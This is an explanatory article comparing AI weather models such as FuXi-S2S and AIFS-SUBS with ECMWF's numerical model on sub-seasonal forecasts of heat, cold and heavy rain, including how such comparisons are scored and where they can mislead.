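# How reliable AI forecasts of heat waves, cold spells and heavy rain are two to six weeks ahead, compared with operational numerical models

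## What a forecast two to six weeks ahead can say about an extreme event

A sub-seasonal forecast covers the period from roughly two to six weeks ahead, between the ordinary weather forecast, which runs to about two weeks, and the seasonal outlook for the coming months. It usually gives weekly averages instead of the weather on a particular day. Farmers, energy companies and water managers plan this far ahead, and emergency services would like early notice of heat waves, cold spells and heavy rain.

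Most of these forecasts come from operational numerical models, which compute the movement of air, heat and moisture from the laws of physics and which weather centres run on a fixed schedule. Researchers usually compare new models with the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). AI forecast models instead learn from past weather data how the atmosphere changes from one step to the next. Since about 2024, the developers of several AI models have reported results as good as the IFS or better at this range. How well either kind of model can forecast depends first on how much of the weather is predictable this far ahead.

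### Why daily detail is lost, and what remains

A forecast starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, which always contains errors, and those errors grow. In 1966 Jule Charney and colleagues reported that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled about every five days, which makes an error eight times as large after fifteen days. Extrapolating from such figures gave a limit of about two weeks for forecasting a particular day's weather, an idea made famous by Edward Lorenz's "butterfly effect". Vonich and Hakim (2025) trace this history in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* and list later estimates, which changed the limit only modestly. In simulations that treat the model as perfect, errors level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

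Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions of 2020 forecasts from GraphCast, an AI model, until each forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the error at ten days by 86%, and a smaller set of forecasts, adjusted to fit 32 days of weather, kept some skill to day 33. The method requires knowing the outcome, so the experiment leaves open whether a forecaster could find such starting conditions in time. The same starting conditions cut the error of a second AI model, Pangu-Weather, by at most 21%, so part of the gain came from cancelling GraphCast's own faults.

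Three weeks ahead, a forecaster can sometimes tell that a whole week is more likely than usual to be hot, but not whether a particular day will be. This is possible because some influences on the weather change slowly. Averaging over seven days cancels much of the unpredictable variation and keeps more of the effect of these slow influences.

The best known of these influences is the Madden–Julian Oscillation (MJO), a paired region of heavy rainfall and drier weather that travels eastward through the tropics and recurs every 30 to 60 days. It disturbs the atmosphere far outside the tropics. *The WWRP/WCRP S2S Project and Its Achievements* (Vitart, Robertson and colleagues, 2025) reports that numerical models can predict the MJO two to four weeks ahead, depending on the model, but underestimate its effect on the North Pacific and Europe.

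In winter, forecasts can also draw on the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere above our weather. Strong westerly winds circle the Arctic there, and in some winters they break down within days while the air warms sharply. Models can predict such a sudden stratospheric warming only one to two weeks ahead. Once it has happened, it raises the chance of cold air reaching places such as northern Europe, so it can improve forecasts for weeks three to six in certain regions.

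Sea surface temperature matters through El Niño and similar patterns, although its influence is still fairly weak at this range. Soil moisture matters most for heat. When the ground is wet, much of the sun's energy goes into evaporation. Once the soil dries past a critical point that varies by location, that energy heats the air instead, and maximum temperatures become very sensitive to further drying.

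All of these influences vary in strength over time. Meteorologists call periods when the atmosphere is more predictable than usual "windows of opportunity". A model's average score over several years combines these periods with others in which it had almost no predictive signal to use.

### From many model runs to a probability

A single run cannot show how uncertain a forecast is, so centres run the model many times for the same dates, with small differences in the starting conditions or in the model. The set of runs is called an ensemble, and each run is a member. The spread is how much the members differ, usually measured by their standard deviation. The share of members in which an event happens serves as its forecast probability.

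Suppose a forecaster wants the odds of a hot week in some city in July, three weeks ahead. The yardstick is the climatology, the distribution of past weather for that place and time of year. The forecaster also needs reforecasts (or hindcasts): forecasts that the centre runs today, with the same model, for the same week in past years. With invented numbers:

| Weekly mean temperature | Average | Hottest third begins at | Hottest tenth begins at |
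|---|---|---|---|
| Past weather | 20.0 °C | 21.0 °C | 23.0 °C |
| The model's reforecasts | 18.5 °C | 19.5 °C | 21.5 °C |

The reforecasts show that the model runs 1.5 °C too cold this far ahead. Debiasing removes this systematic error by comparing a new forecast with the model's own reforecasts instead of with past weather. This year's forecast has 100 members, which average 20.0 °C. Compared with the reforecasts, that is an anomaly (a departure from normal) of +1.5 °C, with 59 members in the hottest third and 24 in the hottest tenth. Compared with past weather, only 32 members fall in the hottest third and 8 in the hottest tenth, about what chance would give.

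The chance of an extreme week has therefore more than doubled, from 10% to 24%, but the odds are still about three to one against it. One July is not enough to judge whether the forecast was good. We would need to collect many weeks with a forecast of 24% and check whether about a quarter of them turned out hot.

ECMWF's *Fact sheet* on sub-seasonal predictions explains that a map of the average anomaly shows how far the centre of the possible outcomes has moved, and should not be read as a prediction of what will happen. For example, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), which announces an experimental AI model, includes a forecast issued on 29 November that put most of Europe about 1 °C above normal for Christmas week. ECMWF presents this as a shift in likelihood.

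ECMWF runs an 11-member reforecast for each of the past 20 years. Its *Creation of SUBS-M-Climate* describes how ECMWF pools five neighbouring start dates to get 1,100 values (20 × 5 × 11) that define what is normal for the model at each place and lead time. Correcting the model's biases makes a large difference for temperature. In *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026) scored ECMWF's forecasts for 2016–2024 on a scale where 0 equals climatology and 1 is perfect. For days 19 to 32, temperature forecasts scored below zero before debiasing and 0.07 to 0.10 after it. Debiased rain forecasts stayed near zero. These scores are global averages over all weeks, not just those with extreme events, but they suggest that the advantage over climatology is small.

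The "past weather" in such comparisons is usually ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of global weather since 1940. It combines observations with a physical model that fills the gaps between them, and gives hourly values on a grid of about 31 km. Most AI forecast models are also trained on it. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues (2026) report in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production* that the first data from ERA5's successor, ERA6, should appear towards the end of 2027. ERA5 is a good record of temperature, but reconstructions of this kind can have larger errors for rain, so some researchers check rain forecasts against gauge measurements instead.

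### The model to beat

ECMWF's long-range ensemble forecasts up to 46 days ahead. According to ECMWF's *Detailed model description*, it had 51 members and ran twice a week until June 2023, and since then it has had 101 members and run daily. Older papers call it the extended-range forecast. ECMWF adopted the name "sub-seasonal" with its November 2024 upgrade.

The increase in ensemble size matters for forecasts of extremes. ECMWF explained in *Extended-range forecasts to be recast in next model upgrade* that 51 members could not always capture small shifts in probability. If an event has a true probability *p* and the ensemble has *N* independent members, the share of members showing the event varies by chance with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). When *p* is 10%, that is about 4 percentage points with 51 members and 3 with 101. With the 11 members of a reforecast it is 9 points,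 nearly as large as the probability itself. A researcher who scores ECMWF only on its reforecasts is therefore scoring a weaker system than the one forecasters use.

Even the full ensemble's forecast can change a lot from one run to the next. ECMWF shows its users successive forecasts for the week of 17 to 23 March 2025. All predicted cold somewhere across northern and central Europe and warmth in the southeast, but the predictions for Britain and Germany ranged from very cold to very warm.

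Other centres run similar systems, and researchers can compare them through the subseasonal-to-seasonal (S2S) database, which grew out of an international project begun in 2013. ECMWF lists thirteen contributing centres, with ensembles of 4 to 101 members and forecasts going back to January 2015. Vitart and colleagues averaged the centres' probabilities for 2018–2023 and found that the combined forecast was better than climatology over most land areas up to week four for temperature and week three for rain, but by week three most of the skill was in the tropics. Between 2015 and 2023, the models gained about three days of skill in predicting the MJO, but only about one day for the main pressure patterns over the North Atlantic and North America.

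### Case studies of past extremes

Averages like these are of little use for judging forecasts of the events people remember. Domeisen, White and colleagues (2022) examined sixteen such events from around the world (four each of heat waves, cold spells, rainfall events and cyclones) in *Advances in the subseasonal prediction of extreme events*. They used forecasts from ECMWF's numerical model or, for the older cases, its 11-member reforecasts.

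In their paper, a "3-week" forecast is for an event in the third week, days 15 to 21, so the event begins about two weeks after the forecast starts. Guan and colleagues instead count days 19 to 25 as week three, following the rules of a forecasting competition. The table gives the share of ensemble members beyond the threshold in three of the cases.

| Event | Threshold | Days 22–28 | Days 15–21 | Days 8–14 |
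|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat, Europe, July 2018 | hottest third | 60% | 86% | 98% |
| Heat, California, July 2018 | hottest tenth | 24% | 12% | 29% |
| Cold, central Europe, January 2017 | coldest third | 45% | 63% | 89% |
| Cold, central Europe, January 2017 | coldest tenth | 18% | 29% | 64% |

The European heat wave was the clearest success, with forecast odds well above the normal 33% more than three weeks ahead, though most ensemble members still predicted much less heat than occurred. California was more typical of the difficulties. The forecast for days 15 to 21 put the probability of an extreme week barely above the normal 10%, although an earlier forecast had put it at 24%. With about 50 members, chance alone could explain much of that difference. For East Asia in August 2013, more than a third of the members predicted a cooler week than normal at days 22 to 28, but in the forecast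 made a week later, essentially all of them predicted a warmer one.

Domeisen and colleagues concluded that the heat waves were predictable three to four weeks ahead, though the forecasts often underestimated the heat, and that the cold spells were predictable two to three weeks ahead. For the cold spells, this means days 8 to 21, and ordinary forecasts cover the first half of that range. For the record cold of late 2010 in northern Europe, the model gave a better than even chance of a cold week at days 15 to 21, but it captured how severe the cold would be only at days 8 to 14.

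The forecasts were worst for heavy rain. For the floods of February 2019 in northeastern Australia, which killed more than 500,000 livestock, the forecast for days 15 to 21 missed the extreme rainfall, and eleven models from the S2S database showed no certain sign of it more than a week ahead. For northwestern Italy in November 2016, the model forecast a wet week that far ahead, but with too little rain and the maximum in the wrong place. The forecast for the January 2016 flood in Ecuador looks better, since the model predicted unusually heavy rain over the right river basin up to three weeks ahead. But its reforecasts for the same area distinguished wet weeks from other weeks little better than guessing would. The successful forecast may therefore be partly due to luck, or to the strong El Niño and persistent MJO that month, and one case is not enough to tell which.

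The choice of cases limits what anyone can infer from them. Domeisen and colleagues selected events for their severity and their effects on society, and within each event they took the week with the most extreme anomaly. They say that these cases do not fully assess the model, and they call for studies that include false alarms, which are extremes that a model forecast but that did not occur. Their selection has no false alarms because it includes only events that happened. They also warn that their bias correction makes the forecasts for some of the older cases look better than they should, because the climatology uses data from years after the event, which forecasters could not have had at the time.

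In *The probabilistic skill of extended-range heat wave forecasts over Europe*, Korhonen, Hyvärinen and colleagues (2025) scored 240 ECMWF reforecasts, chosen by date and spread over every summer from 2000 to 2019, on whether five-day mean temperatures would reach the hottest tenth. At days 15 to 32, the model was reliably better than climatology only in parts of eastern and southeastern Europe. It did somewhat better with long heat waves that had already begun when the forecast started, because it could help predict how long the heat would last.

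## How AI systems produce a forecast several weeks long

All the forecasts of past extremes described so far came from ECMWF's numerical model. Developers have used AI to improve on such forecasts in several ways. An AI forecast model replaces the numerical model altogether. Post-processing uses AI to correct the numerical model's output. A hybrid model computes some processes from physics and learns others from data.

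### Stepping the weather forward

An AI forecast model is a neural network that takes in maps of the current state of the atmosphere, usually together with maps from one step earlier, and returns the maps for one step later. The model then uses its own output as the new starting point and repeats the calculation. In symbols:

*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *f*(*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* − Δ*t*))

Here *x* is the state of the atmosphere, Δ*t* is the length of a step, and *f* is the change that the network has learned to predict from past weather. Many AI models for forecasts of up to about two weeks use six-hour steps. At that rate, a 42-day forecast takes 168 steps, and the errors in each step carry over into the next.

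Training on the whole chain would teach a model to keep those errors small, but training works by tracing each error back through the calculations that produced it, and over dozens of steps this requires a lot of computation and becomes numerically unstable. Developers therefore train models on short chains and rely on them to stay realistic over long ones. In its paper on AIFS-SUBS, an experimental sub-seasonal model, ECMWF also notes that the predictable signal is so weak after two to three weeks that a model trained to forecast the next few days may have trouble learning it. Much of that signal comes from MJO episodes and sudden stratospheric warmings, which are infrequent, so the historical record contains few examples.

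### Blurring

The first AI weather models learned by minimising squared error, which leads them to average the possible outcomes and so understate extremes. Suppose a storm ten days from now will drop 100 mm of rain on one of two neighbouring towns and none on the other, with each equally likely to be hit. A forecast that picks one town is exactly right half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 100 mm in both towns, a total squared error of 100² + 100² = 20,000, so its average is 10,000. A forecast of 50 mm for both towns always has a squared error of 50² + 50² = 5,000. Training therefore favours the 50 mm forecast, although neither town will get 50 mm.

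Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that, in general, the forecast with the smallest squared error is the conditional mean, which is the average of all possible outcomes given the starting conditions. The conditional median has the smallest absolute error. If a town has a 30% chance of 100 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry, the mean is 30 mm and the median is zero, so neither shows that 100 mm is possible.

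The possible outcomes move further apart as lead time grows, so the peaks in their average shrink. Meteorologists call this blurring. Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) show it in *AIFS-CRPS* with wind maps from an ECMWF model trained on squared error. The maps show visibly less fine detail ten days ahead than one day ahead, while the IFS maps keep their detail. Running several squared-error models side by side does not solve the problem, because their forecasts tend to stay too close together.

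Weekly averages do not need fine detail, but a sub-seasonal ensemble needs some members with a very hot or wet week. A model that drifts towards the mean will produce too few of them. Blurring is one possible reason why AI models have often underestimated the peaks of heat waves and tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones*, also list data imbalance, meaning that the strongest events are so rare that a model has few examples to learn from.

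### Training on an ensemble score

Lang and colleagues countered blurring by training the model to produce a good ensemble instead of a single best forecast. They used a version of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is lower for better forecasts. For *M* members *x*₁ … *x*ₘ and an outcome *y*, the "fair" version, which adjusts for the size of the ensemble, is:

fair CRPS = (1/*M*) Σⱼ |*x*ⱼ − *y*| − 1/(2*M*(*M* − 1)) Σⱼ Σₖ |*x*ⱼ − *x*ₖ|

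The first term is the average distance between the members and the outcome. The second is half the average distance between pairs of members, and subtracting it rewards spread. For one of the two towns, an ensemble with every member at 50 mm scores 50 − 0 = 50 whatever happens. If each member instead has an even chance of showing 100 mm or nothing, the average distance to the outcome is still 50, but the average distance between members is also 50, so the expected score is 50 − 25 = 25. Training on this score therefore favours members that look like possible weather over members that all show the average.

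If all members but one match the outcome exactly, the last member can take any value without changing the fair score. Lang and colleagues fixed this flaw by mixing in 5% of the ordinary CRPS, and called the result the "almost fair" CRPS. Their model's forecast maps showed no visible blurring at ten days.

In training, developers often apply the CRPS to each variable and place separately. Beucler and colleagues point out that a model can then give the right odds at every location without producing realistic patterns across them. This matters for widespread extremes, such as a heat wave over half a continent, because they depend on many places being hot, cold or wet at once.

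### FuXi-S2S and AIFS-SUBS

The rest of this comparison refers throughout to two AI forecast models built for this range: FuXi-S2S, which researchers in China published in 2024, and AIFS-SUBS, which ECMWF developed from its medium-range AI ensemble.

| | FuXi-S2S | AIFS-SUBS |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 1 day | 1 day |
| What each step gives | daily averages | conditions at one time of day |
| Grid spacing | 1.5° | about 1° |
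| Highest level | about 20 km | above 40 km |
| Why members differ | learned perturbations inside the network | random noise inside the network |
| Training goal | small absolute error and realistic perturbations | low almost fair CRPS |
| Longest chain in training | 17 days | 3 days |
| Main test years | 2017–2021 | 2007–2011 |

FuXi-S2S compresses the weather of the previous two days into an internal description, perturbs that description at random, and turns the result into the next day's weather. Repeating the calculation with new perturbations produces another ensemble member. The network uses the current weather to estimate which perturbations are plausible, so their size and pattern vary with the weather.

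It learns to do this using a second network, which is needed only during training. The second network also receives the actual weather of the following day and uses it to produce a distribution of perturbations. Training penalises the forecasting network when its own distribution, produced without the following day's weather, differs from the second network's. The developers report much better forecasts with this method than with generic noise added to the starting conditions and fixed perturbations inside the network.

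In the developers' tests on 2017–2021, FuXi-S2S's average forecasts of rain for days 15 to 42 followed the observed variations more closely than ECMWF's reforecasts did, while its temperature forecasts were about equally good. It also gave useful MJO forecasts for 36 days, compared with 30 for ECMWF. As an example, the developers used the 2022 floods in Pakistan, for which FuXi-S2S predicted extreme rain earlier than ECMWF's model did.

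AIFS-SUBS creates its members more simply. Every member receives its own random numbers at each step, and ECMWF used the almost fair CRPS to train the network to turn these numbers into realistic differences in the weather. Training used only four members at a time, but users can generate as many as their computing resources allow.

ECMWF made three main changes to its medium-range design. It lengthened the step from 6 to 24 hours to limit the build-up of errors. It added levels in the stratosphere, which improved forecasts for the lower atmosphere by 1–2% in the northern winter but made little difference to them in other regions and seasons. It also added the heat radiation leaving the top of the atmosphere, which shows where tropical thunderstorms are active and so helps track the MJO. When ECMWF ran its newer medium-range AI model to the same lead times, with six-hour steps and a finer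 grid, the model developed strong biases after the first two weeks.

The long time step limits forecasts of heat. ECMWF notes that AIFS-SUBS takes in the weather at only one time of day and cannot represent the daily cycle. FuXi-S2S does not predict daily maximum or minimum temperatures. Neither model can therefore directly forecast a run of hot nights or of days above a given maximum temperature, which is how many heat warnings define the hazard. AIFS-SUBS also predicts only the atmosphere, not the ocean, land or sea ice. ECMWF expects that adding them would help most in the tropics and for surface weather over land.

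The main practical advantage of AIFS-SUBS is its low energy use. One 46-day member uses about 200 times less energy than an IFS member, although the IFS has a finer grid and 137 vertical levels, compared with 18 in AIFS-SUBS. ECMWF suggests that this could allow real-time ensembles of about 1,000 members. For an event with a true probability of 10%, chance variation in the forecast probability would then be about 1 percentage point, down from 3 with the current 101 members. A larger ensemble would not correct errors that all the members share.

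### How AIFS-SUBS compares with the IFS

A fair test needs enough years outside the model's training data to include several MJO episodes and stratospheric warmings. ECMWF kept 2007–2011 out of training for this purpose. It then scored AIFS-SUBS and the IFS on weekly averages, after removing each model's average bias, using five start dates a month and ten ensemble members.

In the Northern Hemisphere, ECMWF found the two models about equal for most variables from week two to week six. In the tropics, AIFS-SUBS was better in week two for the surface and lower atmosphere, and about equal after that for most variables. In weeks five and six it was notably worse for air temperature near the surface, temperature about 1.5 km up, and the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, which describes the circulation in the middle of the atmosphere. In the tropical stratosphere it was better throughout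 weeks two to six.

AIFS-SUBS had smaller biases than the IFS for most variables, but debiasing removes much of this difference from the final forecast. The gain for the MJO may be more useful. AIFS-SUBS skilfully forecast the MJO's thunderstorm activity for 33 days, against 25 for the IFS. For the standard MJO index, which also includes winds, the difference in the probability score was not significant beyond day 12. ECMWF warns that five years contain few independent MJO episodes, so the eight-day gain needs confirmation.

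The test years also lie between two periods of training data, 1979–2006 and 2012–2024. Training on the years either side may have given AIFS-SUBS some information about the climate of the test years, which it would not have in a real forecast. ECMWF entered a version of the model in a real-time competition, where it did not have this advantage, and its average score was similar to that of the IFS.

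These results support the statement that AIFS-SUBS matches the IFS on average over all weeks. They say much less about heat waves or floods.

On 4 December 2026, ECMWF announced that it had begun running AIFS-SUBS experimentally in real time. ECMWF publishes the forecast charts and has released the trained model for anyone to download.

### Correcting a forecast that already exists

Meteorologists were using machine learning to correct numerical forecasts before AI models could forecast on their own, according to the review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). Beyond ordinary debiasing, machine learning can find errors that depend on location, season or forecast confidence.

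Probabilistic bias correction (PBC), which Guan and colleagues developed, works on probabilities instead of weather maps. It first turns an ensemble into a probability for each fifth of the climatology, from the coldest to the hottest or from the driest to the wettest. Two small machine-learning models then correct these probabilities separately:

- Debias++ learns how far the forecast probabilities have been off for each place, time of year and category. If a model has regularly given the hottest fifth too much probability in July, Debias++ lowers it. The method also chooses which past period to learn from.
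- Persistence++ blends the forecast with climatology and recent observed weather. It can, for example, learn how much a warm spell in the past few weeks should raise the odds of warmth three weeks from now.

PBC adjusts the two results where needed to make them valid probabilities, and averages them. Guan and colleagues retrain it every day, using only data that would have been available when the forecast was issued.

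For days 19 to 32 in 2016–2024, PBC raised the score of ECMWF's debiased temperature forecasts by 26–37%. Those scores were so low that the corrected forecasts were still much closer in skill to climatology than to a perfect forecast. For rain, PBC roughly tripled the raw forecast's score of 0.023. Persistence++ contributed most of the gain over debiased forecasts, and on its own it scored significantly higher than them for every variable and week except pressure in week four. Debias++ brought smaller improvements.

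Blending with climatology makes a forecast more cautious. This improves the average score of an overconfident model, but it can weaken a justified warning of an extreme. Guan and colleagues use a separate version of PBC for extremes. It divides the climatology into twentieths, so the bottom and top categories cover the lowest and highest 5% of weeks.

PBC grew out of adaptive bias correction, an earlier method that corrected predicted temperatures and rainfall amounts directly. Mouatadid, Orenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive bias correction for improved subseasonal forecasting*, reported that the earlier method improved ECMWF's sub-seasonal skill over the contiguous United States by 60–90% for temperature and 40–69% for rain. Those figures are for single-value forecasts in one country, so they are not comparable with PBC's global probability scores.

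PoET is a neural network that takes in all the members of an ECMWF ensemble forecast together and returns a corrected version of each. One part of the network processes spatial patterns, and another part, a transformer, relates the members to one another. The output is still a set of weather maps, so a user can calculate the probability of any event from it, whereas PBC gives probabilities only for the categories it was trained on.

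PBC can also be applied to forecasts that PoET has already corrected. In 2024, PoET's forecasts for days 19 to 32 scored 0.16 to 0.19 for temperature and 0.03 to 0.04 for rain. PBC raised the temperature scores by a further 5–7% and the rain scores by a further 68–98%. PBC can correct AI forecast models too. In 2025, it doubled AIFS-SUBS's average score across temperature, rain and pressure, which was 0.03 before correction.

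Guan and colleagues also compared PBC-corrected ECMWF forecasts with FuXi-S2S for 2017–2021. The corrected forecasts were better in at least 96% of grid cells for each variable. The researchers were testing their own method, but the result suggests that an AI model that is better than the raw numerical forecast may still be worse than the same forecast after a good correction.

Post-processing of this kind still depends on the numerical model. Even when PoET beats ECMWF's model, it uses that model's forecast as input. AI models that run on their own also depend on numerical models for most of their training data and usually for their starting conditions, as Beucler and colleagues stress.

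### Hybrid models

A hybrid model still solves the physical equations for large-scale air movement but learns some of the rest from data, such as the effects of clouds too small for its grid. CliMA-S2S, which Beucler and colleagues describe, combines an atmosphere and land model of this type with a final statistical correction. It makes a single run rather than an ensemble and estimates the uncertainty from past weather data. Their published example, a forecast started in July 1997 for days 15 to 21, did better than climatology, but one forecast is weak evidence of the model's general skill.

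Because a hybrid keeps its physics explicit, its developers can sometimes trace an error to a cause. Early CliMA-S2S runs started with a simplified freezing condition instead of a map of the actual sea ice. This caused errors in polar temperature and pressure that lasted beyond the first week. The developers kept many of the fixes they made for these forecasts in later versions of their climate model.

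### Events stronger than any in the training data

A numerical model can produce a record-breaking storm if its equations lead to one. An AI model learns from past weather, so it is less clear what it will forecast when conditions go beyond those it was trained on. The best-studied case is the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a University of Chicago study, examined how three AI models forecast it.

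In ERA5, the heaviest 12-hour rainfall averaged over a 100 km square around the city was 60 mm. The highest value for that area in the models' training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both predicted more than 50 mm. FuXi, the medium-range relative of FuXi-S2S, predicted the right time and place but less than 33 mm of rain. GraphCast still predicted more than 40 mm eight days ahead, and AIFS did about as well at seven to eight days. ECMWF found that its numerical model had also forecast the event quite accurately, so the case does not show an advantage for AI.

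Sun and colleagues distinguish two ways a model could learn to predict a strong storm near Dubai. In extrapolation, it would learn from weaker storms nearby and correctly predict a stronger one. In translocation, it would learn from equally strong storms of the same type in other regions. They found many such storms elsewhere in the northern middle latitudes and subtropics, and found that GraphCast and AIFS use information from far outside the region even in a single six-hour step.

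An earlier experiment by the same group provides stronger evidence for translocation. The researchers retrained another AI model, FourCastNet, on data without Category 3 to 5 tropical cyclones, and it could no longer forecast Category 5 storms. When they removed those cyclones only from the Atlantic or only from the Pacific, the model could still forecast Category 5 storms in that ocean. Repeating this test with GraphCast or AIFS would have cost too much, so translocation remains the likely but unproven explanation in the Dubai case.

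The university announced the work in October 2026 through the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth, under the title *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The title is broader than the result, because the rain was unprecedented for Dubai but not for the training data as a whole, and Sun and colleagues found no evidence that the models extrapolated beyond that data. They also report that the models forecast some events poorly even when those events were within the global range of the training data, near its upper end.

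Larger comparisons of record-breaking events have given conflicting results. *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) favours numerical models, while *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) favours AI for heat. The change from single forecasts to probabilistic training, which reduces blurring, may explain part of the difference. Both studies concern medium-range models, which forecast up to about two weeks ahead. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) treats it as an open question whether models that learn from data can produce events more extreme than any in their training data.

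There is less evidence for longer lead times. One AI model for seasonal forecasts had difficulty predicting values of the North Atlantic Oscillation outside the range of its training data. This pressure pattern strongly affects European winters. The Dubai result offers little reassurance for weeks three to six, because a model can follow the development of a particular storm from its starting conditions eight days ahead but not three weeks ahead.

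## Setting up a fair comparison with an operational model

Studies disagree about whether AI or numerical models forecast record-breaking weather better, partly because researchers set up the comparison differently. In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's high-resolution numerical model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022, one to ten days ahead. The models' ranking changed with the scoring method, even though the forecasts and records stayed the same.

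Before computing any score, researchers choose the event, the start dates, the reference data, the form of the numerical forecast and the years they keep out of training. Skill scores for forecasts two to six weeks ahead are often around 0.1 or lower, so any of these choices can change a score by as much as the difference between the models.

### What counts as the event

Sub-seasonal studies usually define an extreme relative to the climatology of each place and time of year. *A machine learning model that outperforms conventional global subseasonal forecast models* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced FuXi-S2S, counts rainfall as extreme when its one- or two-week average is in the wettest tenth. Guan and colleagues use the top and bottom 5% of weeks. *Skillful Subseasonal-to-Seasonal Forecasting of Extreme Events* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TianXing-S2S, an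 AI model that also predicts soil moisture and sea surface temperature, and scores it on the top 5% and top 1% of daily values.

A higher threshold is closer to what people mean by an extreme, but it leaves fewer cases. Four years with two start dates a week give about 420 forecasts for each place and lead time. Around 42 outcomes will be in the top 10% and only about four in the top 1%, and some of those four may belong to the same hot spell. Averaging over the globe adds cases, but they are not all independent because neighbouring places often share a heat wave.

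The reference years matter because the climate is warming. If weekly temperatures follow a bell curve and have risen by 0.3 standard deviations since the reference years, about 16% of weeks now fall in the "hottest tenth". Any model that reflects the warming will beat the outdated climatology without predicting anything about a particular week. Chen and colleagues avoid this by estimating the linear trend over 2002–2016 and removing it from both forecasts and observations.

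Changing the averaging period can reverse a result. Chen and colleagues found that, in the tropics, ECMWF's model had better probability scores than FuXi-S2S for single weeks, from week three to week six, but worse scores for two-week averages. Their week three covers days 15 to 21, which are easier to forecast than the days 19 to 25 used by Guan and colleagues.

The choice of region also affects the comparison. For rain, both models in Chen and colleagues' study did better over the ocean than over land, and most of their skill was in the tropics. A global average can therefore look good because of places where few people live. The AI Weather Quest, ECMWF's real-time forecasting competition, scores temperature and rain only over land and leaves out places where at least 80% of past weeks had no rain. ECMWF warns that very dry regions can still inflate a relative skill score.

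In case studies, researchers often choose the dates to fit the event after it has happened, which a forecaster issuing outlooks for fixed weeks cannot do. If six days are 6 °C above normal, with normal weather on either side, a seven-day window that covers the whole spell averages 5.1 °C above normal. If the spell instead falls across two calendar weeks, three days in each, both weeks average only 2.6 °C above normal, and neither may count as extreme.

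### Start dates, versions and grids

Two models being compared should start from the same dates, because some weeks are much more predictable than others. Chen and colleagues and Mu and colleagues both ran their AI models from the start dates of ECMWF's reforecasts. Guan and colleagues could not do this when they compared their corrected ECMWF forecasts with FuXi-S2S, because the published FuXi-S2S forecasts followed a different schedule. They had 522 target dates for one system and 514 for the other, and few coincided. Over five years, most of the differences in the weather should average out, but the two systems cannot be compared week by week.

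When forecasts start twice a week, successive forecasts cover overlapping weeks, so they are not independent tests. To judge significance, Chen and colleagues built 1,000 artificial sets of forecasts by randomly picking one of the two models for each date. This treats every date as independent and can make a chance difference look significant. Guan and colleagues instead resampled blocks of consecutive dates, which accounts for the overlap.

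Papers also use different versions of ECMWF's model. Chen and colleagues used version 47r3, Mu and colleagues used 48r1, and ECMWF used 49r1 in its own comparison with AIFS-SUBS. Because ECMWF runs its reforecasts with a recent version, a reforecast for 2017 comes from a better model than forecasters had in 2017. This helps the numerical model in a comparison, but the small size of the reforecast ensemble puts it at a disadvantage.

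Both AI papers compare the models on a 1.5° grid, with points about 165 km apart at the equator. ECMWF's model runs at a resolution of about 36 km. Averaging its output over the coarser grid makes the comparison possible but removes local peaks, which matter most for heavy rain. A model that scores well on this grid may still forecast rain poorly over a single town or small river basin.

### The reference data

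Most studies treat ERA5 as the truth, which favours models trained on it. Suppose ERA5 is 1 °C too warm in a mountain valley. An AI model trained on ERA5 will tend to reproduce that error without being penalised, while a numerical model that predicts the real temperature will appear to be 1 °C too cold. Biegert and colleagues give this as a reason to check forecasts against independent observations. They add that ECMWF produces ERA5 afterwards, so it may include information that a numerical model did not have when its forecast started. An AI forecast that starts from ERA5 could benefit from it.

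Debiasing should reduce the first problem. Calculating each model's anomalies from its own reforecasts removes a constant difference, such as 1 °C. Errors that vary with the weather remain, for example if ERA5 puts too little rain in the strongest storms. Because ERA5 rainfall is known to differ from observations, Chen and colleagues also evaluated their rain forecasts against a separate dataset, the Global Precipitation Climatology Project.

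Another option is the operational analysis, the estimate of current weather that ECMWF makes for its real-time forecasts. Biegert and colleagues used it to score all four of their models. They acknowledge that this slightly favours the numerical model, which is closely tied to how ECMWF produces the analysis.

The choice of starting data can also lower an AI model's score. ECMWF used operational analyses for part of the final training of the main version of AIFS-SUBS. When started from ERA5 for forecasts in 2025–26, that version scored slightly below one trained only on ERA5. ECMWF attributes the lower score to the mismatch between the model's training data and the data used to start the forecasts.

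### Raw and debiased forecasts

Researchers can compare an AI model with the raw numerical forecast or with the debiased one. For temperature and pressure, the raw forecast is much easier to beat. In Guan and colleagues' results for days 19 to 32, it did worse than climatology for both variables. Debiasing raised its ranked probability skill score (RPSS) to 0.06–0.11 for pressure, and the gain for temperature was similar. An AI model with a score of 0.03 would therefore beat the raw forecast but score well below the debiased one.

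For rain, debiasing had the opposite effect, reducing the raw forecast's small positive score to nearly zero. The loss was larger in a separate test on weeks with floods, where debiasing removed nearly all of a score of 0.04 to 0.06. Scoring only flood weeks favours a forecast that is too wet, which may explain part of that loss but not the loss over all weeks.

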